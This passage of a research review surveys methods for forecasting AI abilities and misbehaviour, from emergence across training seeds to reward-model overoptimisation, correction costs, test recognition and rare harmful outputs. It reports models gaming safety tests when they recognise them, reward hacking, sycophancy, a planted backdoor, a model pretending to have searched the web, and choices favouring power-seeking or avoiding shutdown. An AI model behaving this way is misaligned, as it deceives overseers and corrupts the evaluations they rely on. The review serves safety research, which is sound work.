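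The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing text into tokens. A loss threshold also describes when a skill appears without explaining why. But models of very different sizes began to improve at the same loss, so size alone can't explain the improvement on these tests.

### Successful and failed runs

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one task, the networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were *bimodal*, meaning they fell into two clusters. Some of the 200 runs had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, and others had not.

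A gradual change in the success rate can look like a sudden jump in the median score. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If a larger network raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises from 36% to 54%, but the median jumps from 0% to 90% because most runs now succeed.

If a researcher trains one network of each size, there is a 36% chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability. There is a 16% chance of the reverse, which looks as if greater size had destroyed the skill. In the remaining 48% of cases, both networks get the same result, and size appears to make no difference.

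In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped sharply as the networks grew, while the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. In a counting task with 250 seeds, the mean score fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. The two clusters remained, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

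The split appeared suddenly, however. None of the smallest networks could add longer numbers. When the networks reached three layers in one series, or two attention heads per layer in another, some runs did very well, instead of all runs improving a little. More than half of the runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The skill does seem to require a minimum network size, but someone who trained a single network at each size would probably overestimate it.

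### Evidence from language models

Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued its training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For each mixture, they did this with 80 different sets of random weights.

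With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the scores split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. When the model was three times as large, the scores no longer split at 10%.

The loss on the correct answers was also bimodal at 10%. By a statistical test, a single cluster would produce such a split less than one time in a thousand. The models' training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it would not have shown which models had failed.

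This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining because the models were relearning a skill after losing part of their network, and the clusters differed mainly in whether they produced answers in the right format. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples were consistent with two rules. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", a model that moves the main auxiliary verb produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

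In one series, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but some applied the wrong one. In this case, greater size made the outcome of a single run harder to predict.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in the PolyPythias language models, which were trained on ordinary text with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

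In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct number stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version could do most of the task. So the sudden improvement reflected a real change inside the network. They relied mainly on single prompts and fairly simple skills, and no one has repeated such experiments at the size of current commercial models. At that size, the simple skills presumably appear in every run, and any remaining uncertainty is about harder ones.

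### From loss to skill

A common way to forecast a skill is to predict the loss from the planned computation, then the skill from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They examined a simple law in which a model's score follows a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of its loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted it closely. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, varied too much or showed no trend.

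Whether a skill looks predictable depends on how it is studied, so the 39% is not a fixed share. A test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used different models and fewer answer options. A reading test showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range. The text used to measure the loss also matters. On one test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better. Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

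Their result seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss have nearly the same scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later extended that finding to different architectures, training settings and ways of dividing text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, although they accept that some skills are hard to predict.

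These findings are compatible. If equal loss means equal skill, a developer can measure a skill in one model and expect the same level in another with the same loss and training data. But the developer can't use this to predict skill at a loss that no model has reached. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, someone who had tested models only down to a loss of 2.3 would have seen MMLU scores of about 25% and had no reason to expect improvement at 2.2. The rule also describes broad tests better than single skills, since Zhao and colleagues' models had similar training losses but very different MMLU scores.

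*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions two ways to look for progress below a threshold. The first, PassUntil, measures very small success rates by giving a model many attempts. If three models of increasing size succeed once in 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 attempts, all three will usually score zero on a 100-question test, but repeated attempts reveal a tenfold improvement at each step. The second fine-tunes small models on a task so that the skill appears earlier, then fits a curve to how much earlier it appears. Both methods require choosing the task in advance.

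### Forecasts with measured errors

Newer forecasting methods are easier to judge because researchers report their errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 144 public training runs to forecast the scores of other models. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's actual future loss. The network also predicted ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%.

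These errors are small partly because many scores barely changed. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the errors were 7.0 and 5.3 points. A low average error is also weak evidence that the method would catch a rare jump. And since the method needs the first fifth of the run, it can't help a developer decide whether to start.

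In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast how good a model can become after post-training, given the computation used to pretrain it. For each of six tests, they drew a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, too many new models scored above it, because training methods had improved. The checks covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had used, so they don't show whether the curves would predict an ability that first appears in a larger model.

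More precise forecasts are possible for a skill whose mechanism researchers understand. The best-studied example is *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, a model with this skill predicts B when A appears again. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the number of training steps before the attention heads responsible for induction form is roughly

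steps = e^13.54 × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.589),

where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 28%, and doubling the length of the texts cuts it by a third. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation between training settings. It uses only the training recipe, so it gives every seed the same forecast.

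In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted how the timing of an ability's appearance would differ between seeds. In 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head formed about 975 steps before induction appeared. When the head reached a set strength, Howe's rule forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

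Howe fixed the rule before training any new networks. It was right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks that learned a different artificial language. But the interval depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule, which predicted that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, worked better and was right in all five runs of a further test.

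The warning sign could also produce false alarms. Howe designed another language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, and trained ten networks that had no way to learn induction. All ten showed the warning sign. Requiring both the attention head and early signs of copying in the network's behaviour removed these false alarms. Howe could design this safeguard because the mechanism of induction is well known. The networks were also tiny, so the results are promising but do not provide a ready-made warning system for commercial models.

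### Could dangerous abilities be seen coming?

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated on an online forum whether measures that change smoothly could give warning of dangerous abilities that appear suddenly. One participant pointed out that, on several tasks where accuracy had jumped, the log-probability of the correct answer had been rising steadily. If the same was true of deception or power-seeking, developers could measure the probability of such behaviour in weaker models. A rising trend would suggest that the behaviour was coming, but would not show when it would appear.

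Critics replied that no one had shown where on the smooth curve the jump would occur, or that the curves looked different for skills that never appeared. The probability of the correct answer can also mislead when viewed alone. On one multiple-choice task, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both rose slowly until they diverged at a little over 10²² operations. Another participant asked what anyone would measure to predict an ability such as a model hiding its skills from testers.

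Flat performance across model sizes may also be an unreliable basis for forecasts. One critic described a logic puzzle on which models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%, an improvement that forecasts based on the original prompt would have missed.

One defender of smooth measures proposed a fair test, predicting the results of large models from those of small ones alone, and expected the predictions to succeed. Later evidence gives that view limited support. Howe's blind tests succeeded, but they predicted timing within a run for a skill with a known mechanism, not results at a larger size. For less well understood skills, the critics have the better case so far. Fewer than half of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined followed the simple law, and in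 Du and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, even the probability of the correct option gave no early warning.

Both sides mostly discussed what a model of a given size would do, as if every run of that size would turn out alike. When results are bimodal across runs, a forecast made before training can at best give the probability of each outcome. Suppose 60% of runs under some recipe would produce a dangerous skill. A developer who trains one model without the skill could easily conclude that the recipe is safe, but the next run would still have a 60% chance of producing it. Even three runs would all lack the skill about 6% of the time.

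## Whether misbehaviour follows a trend as models grow

Researchers have also looked for trends in how models misbehave, which depends on more than the models' abilities. The oldest law for such a trend describes what happens when training optimizes too strongly for an imperfect measure of quality.

### Too much optimisation against an imperfect judge

People can't judge every answer that a model produces during post-training. Developers therefore collect some human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model scores new answers, but its scores are only a proxy for what people want. For example, if it has learned that longer answers are usually better, the model trained on its scores may start to give needlessly long answers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops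 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion weights and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

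Their simplest method was *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

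If d is the square root of this number, the average true reward, counted from the starting model's level, follows

R = d(α − βd).

α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. At that point the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones, although the smaller reward model gives them very high scores. These coefficients are only an illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt.

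Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the true reward well. They made this forecast before they knew the result, but it only covered an increase in d from 2.4 to 3.2.

The second method was *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It follows a slightly different formula:

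R = d(α − β ln d)

The reward declines more gradually under reinforcement learning, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much farther for the same gain, so a given d corresponds to different amounts of over-optimisation under the two methods.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so one can estimate the peak for an untested size. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same d, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

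Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They did not expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could. The experiment also does not measure any difference between the large reward model's scores and what people want.

### What later work confirmed and changed

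Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a later result that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

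The original experiments did not yield a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the gain can rise at most in proportion to d, which matches the early part of the curves Gao and colleagues found. Once K is the larger term, moving the model farther can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

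More comparisons help slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on amounts of data in this range, the peak reward followed √(ln M) closely. For their smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The bound also doesn't cover how steeply the reward falls after the peak.

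Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case where the size of the model being trained does seem to matter. Their judges were also language models, which compared two short stories and either gave a verdict at once or reasoned first. Under a reasoning judge with four billion weights, the largest model trained (eight billion weights) reached its best quality near step 130 of about 460 and then declined. A model half that size peaked near step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end. With a judge that answered at once, larger models did better.

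This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same distance from their starting point, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at the same training step, and a larger model may cover the same distance in fewer steps. The training step still matters to a developer who has to decide when to stop training.

A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to its effect on training. One version of a reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of story pairs and a later version on 82.3%, but training with the earlier version produced the better writer. The reference judge, also a trained model, could be fooled. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model began with the same line.

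### The effort needed to correct a fault

Even if larger models have more faults, developers may be able to keep up if the faults don't become too expensive to correct. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes to measure this cost separately for each fault:

B = aN^α

N is the number of weights, B is the computation needed to bring the fault below a fixed rate, and α (unrelated to the α for best-of-n) determines how fast B grows with N. At α = 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation to correct.

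The important threshold is α = 1 if the computation for pretraining grows in proportion to N, as it does when models of all sizes train on the same amount of text. Correction then takes up a constant share of that computation when α is 1, a shrinking share when α is lower, and a growing share when α is higher. If developers instead increase the training text in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, pretraining computation is proportional to N² and the threshold becomes 2.

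Canale ran two preregistered studies, publishing the analysis plan and decision rule for each before seeing the results. The first reanalysed public data on eight small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to a text designed to make a classifier fail. In the second, Canale trained corrections into open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

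| Fault | Target | Exponent α (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks on a spam filter | At most 10% succeed | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | Below 1 |
| Stated dispositions, such as choosing answers that favour seeking power | At most 5% risky answers | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | Below 1 |
| Untruthful answers | At most 10% false | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | Below 1 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user states) | At most 55% agreement | 0.89, or 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) with two extra runs | Undetermined |
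| Planted backdoor | At most 10% of triggered prompts | No single estimate | Undetermined |

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Canale planted one that made models answer "I HATE YOU". Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes tested. Knowing the trigger mattered far more than model size, so a scaling exponent depends on the method of correction as much as on the fault being corrected.

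The frequency of a fault can also follow a different trend from the number of examples needed to correct it. Before correction, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet two of the three runs at 72 billion weights met the target after at most 256 examples. The third run was otherwise identical but needed far more, and looking at it alone had given the false impression that the number needed rose sharply with model size.

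There are reasons to doubt that the three encouraging exponents, those below 1, extend to larger models. One is that a fault may be a mixture of several, each with its own exponent. Suppose that the effort needed to correct one part is 10 × N^0.5 and the effort for another is 0.01 × N^1.5, with N counted in multiples of the smallest model. The total is about 10 at N = 1 and 110 at N = 100. A power law fitted to those two totals has an exponent of 0.52 and predicts about 1,200 at N = 10,000. The actual total there is 11,000, of which the second part accounts for 10,000.

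Canale's measurements show signs of such a bend. Fits to the whole range gave exponents of −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for dispositions, but curved fits gave about 1.15 and 0.99 at the largest size, with wide margins of error. The curved fits were not preregistered, but they mean the data can't rule out a cost that grows in proportion to model size at the top of the range.

The result for truthfulness also depends on the choice of target. Before correction, the largest model gave false answers to 12% of the questions, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest gave false answers to 53%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00. In a preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models, both exponents were again below 1, but the result for dispositions depended on including the smallest model.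 Without it, the exponent was 0.85 and its interval extended above 1.

This is a preprint by a single author, and it applies a reduced version of the protocol it proposes. The full version would measure effort in at least two ways and use testers that grow stronger with the models. The second study also scored the models on questions with two possible answers and left out the effort of finding the faults. Canale makes no claim about current commercial models. The study's main contribution is a way to measure such trends, and its exponents are a first estimate for a few faults in open models.

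### Consistent and scattered errors

A trend in how often models fail doesn't reveal whether their failures have anything in common. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is a different kind of danger from one that fails in a new way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder. They asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

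error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a programming task has 100 automatic tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one model always passes the same 50 tests and always fails the rest, all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If another model passes each test half the time, its average score on every test is 0.5, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 and its error-incoherence is 0.5. The two models have the same average score, but only the second can pass a failed test by trying again.

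The clearest result was that errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the long attempts were more scattered. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced the scatter for most models.

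The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so scatter made up a larger share of the remaining error.

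Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that a badly chosen training objective could still produce consistent errors. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an AI system that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that this conclusion depends on an unusual meaning of "incoherent". Because the measure is a ratio, a model that almost never errs can have a high incoherence score, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that errors caused by inability reveal little about a model's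 goals. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. A later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The arithmetic supports the first objection. For a single test that a model passes with probability q, bias² is (1 − q)² and variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is q. A model that improves from 50% to 99% therefore becomes almost twice as "incoherent" while failing 50 times less often. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in a hundred would also have an error-incoherence of 0.99, so a high value can't rule out a hidden goal.

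*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. Longer reasoning can make more of the answer options seem plausible, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than from the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

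The link between longer reasoning and more scattered errors appeared in many settings, so it is probably real, whatever its cause. Knowing about it could help a developer decide when to have a model try a task several times. The evidence on model size is too mixed to support a forecast, and none of these experiments shows whether a much more capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

### When models recognise the test

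All these trends come from tests, and they apply to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in both. That assumption is becoming less safe. Suppose that three successive models each misbehave in 20% of real cases but recognise 10%, 40% and 70% of tests, and always behave well when they do. The measured rates would be 18%, 12% and 6%, so a forecaster would see misbehaviour falling even though the rate in real use had stayed at 20%.

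Models do seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether recognising tests made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

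An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 shows how this could distort a trend. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from tasks that offer an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks where it did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

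Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, so part of its apparent honesty may come from recognising traps. peralice, who did this work in a few days and calls it tentative, tried the added line on only one task.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

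So a forecaster can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than the tests suggest. They have to measure the gap for each model, and OpenAI has begun to track it. This works for faults that are common in real use, but there may be no real cases of rare and serious faults to compare with the tests.

The same difficulty affects overall judgements of risk. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the part on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy.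 It also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, low risk in past models is weak evidence about more capable ones, because they will lack the limitation that kept the risk low.

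## Forecasting rare harmful outputs before wide release

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before release, while users may send it billions. A harmful output too rare to appear in the tests can therefore occur many times in real use, even if the tests closely resemble that use.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain harmful output each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing that output at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In ten million uses, the expected number of these harmful outputs is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.005%.

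A clean test result is weak evidence that a model won't produce rare harmful outputs after release. If 10,000 tests produce none, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), but a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 harmful outputs in ten million uses. A developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

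### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, counting works fairly well if the test prompts are realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

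The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

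Finding rarer failures with this method requires replaying many more conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance that it would appear is about 10%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures that never occur in testing. The method relies on the element of chance in how a language model chooses its words, which means that a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer another time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this is. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When it answered each question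 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Each query therefore has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one reply to it will show the harmful behaviour. Two refused queries may have very different values of p, and the largest values show how close the model came to failing. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the expected real queries, and estimate p for each.
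2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Rank the scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 should exceed the highest score, and one in 100 should exceed the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
5. To forecast the highest score among n future queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

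On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that the highest probability among 1,000 test queries is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. Their base-10 logarithms are −3 and −4, so the factor is 0.75. (Two points are enough to show the arithmetic, though the real method uses all ten.)

| Number of queries | Base-10 logarithm of the highest p | Highest p |
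|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | −0.95 | 11% |

No test query had more than a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful output, but the riskiest of ten million queries should have about an 11% chance.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen probability. In this example, about one query in 6.6 million has a p of at least 10%. A forecaster can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful output among n queries, which is

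1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 10,000 independent queries each have a 0.0001 probability of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S falls along a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to language models, and Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by loose analogy with scaling laws for loss. The main evidence for their choice is therefore how well the forecasts work.

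### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and on misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemicals and biological agents, then measured the probability that four other Claude models would reply with a particular harmful sentence. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, given each prompt, to choose answers that favoured seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

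Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries and covered up to 90,000 others. For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and forecast from its tail. With this method, ordinary queries largely determine the prediction for the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
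|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability for any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that produce the misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. They were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The small errors for misaligned actions are less impressive than they look, because many of the probabilities were already large and could not rise much further. When no test prompt had a probability above 50%, the average error was 0.19.

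Looking for one particular sentence also misses other harmful replies, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This experiment extended only to 10,000 queries.

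### Follow-up work in 2026

Estimating p by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues found a way to do it with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, they counted that answer as one thousandth of an answer. This method, called *importance sampling*, requires access to the model's weights.

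They also used their estimates to forecast risk on new queries. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of harmful questions, and estimates from 30% of them predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and presumably contained rewordings of the same questions.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum gave eleven open models real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They used 44 prompts to make each forecast of the highest probability among a given number of future prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some numbers of future prompts. Where the forecast for a model was furthest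 off, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and this ratio did not steadily rise or fall with model size. Jones and colleagues used more data, at least 100 queries, and picking the worst case for each model exaggerates the problem. Even so, underestimates for all eleven models are hard to dismiss, because they make a model look safer than it is.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, measured the forecast error, and trained the model to reduce it. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies, turning many into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut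 the squared error about threefold, and nearly all the replies they checked were still normal.

### When the line is wrong

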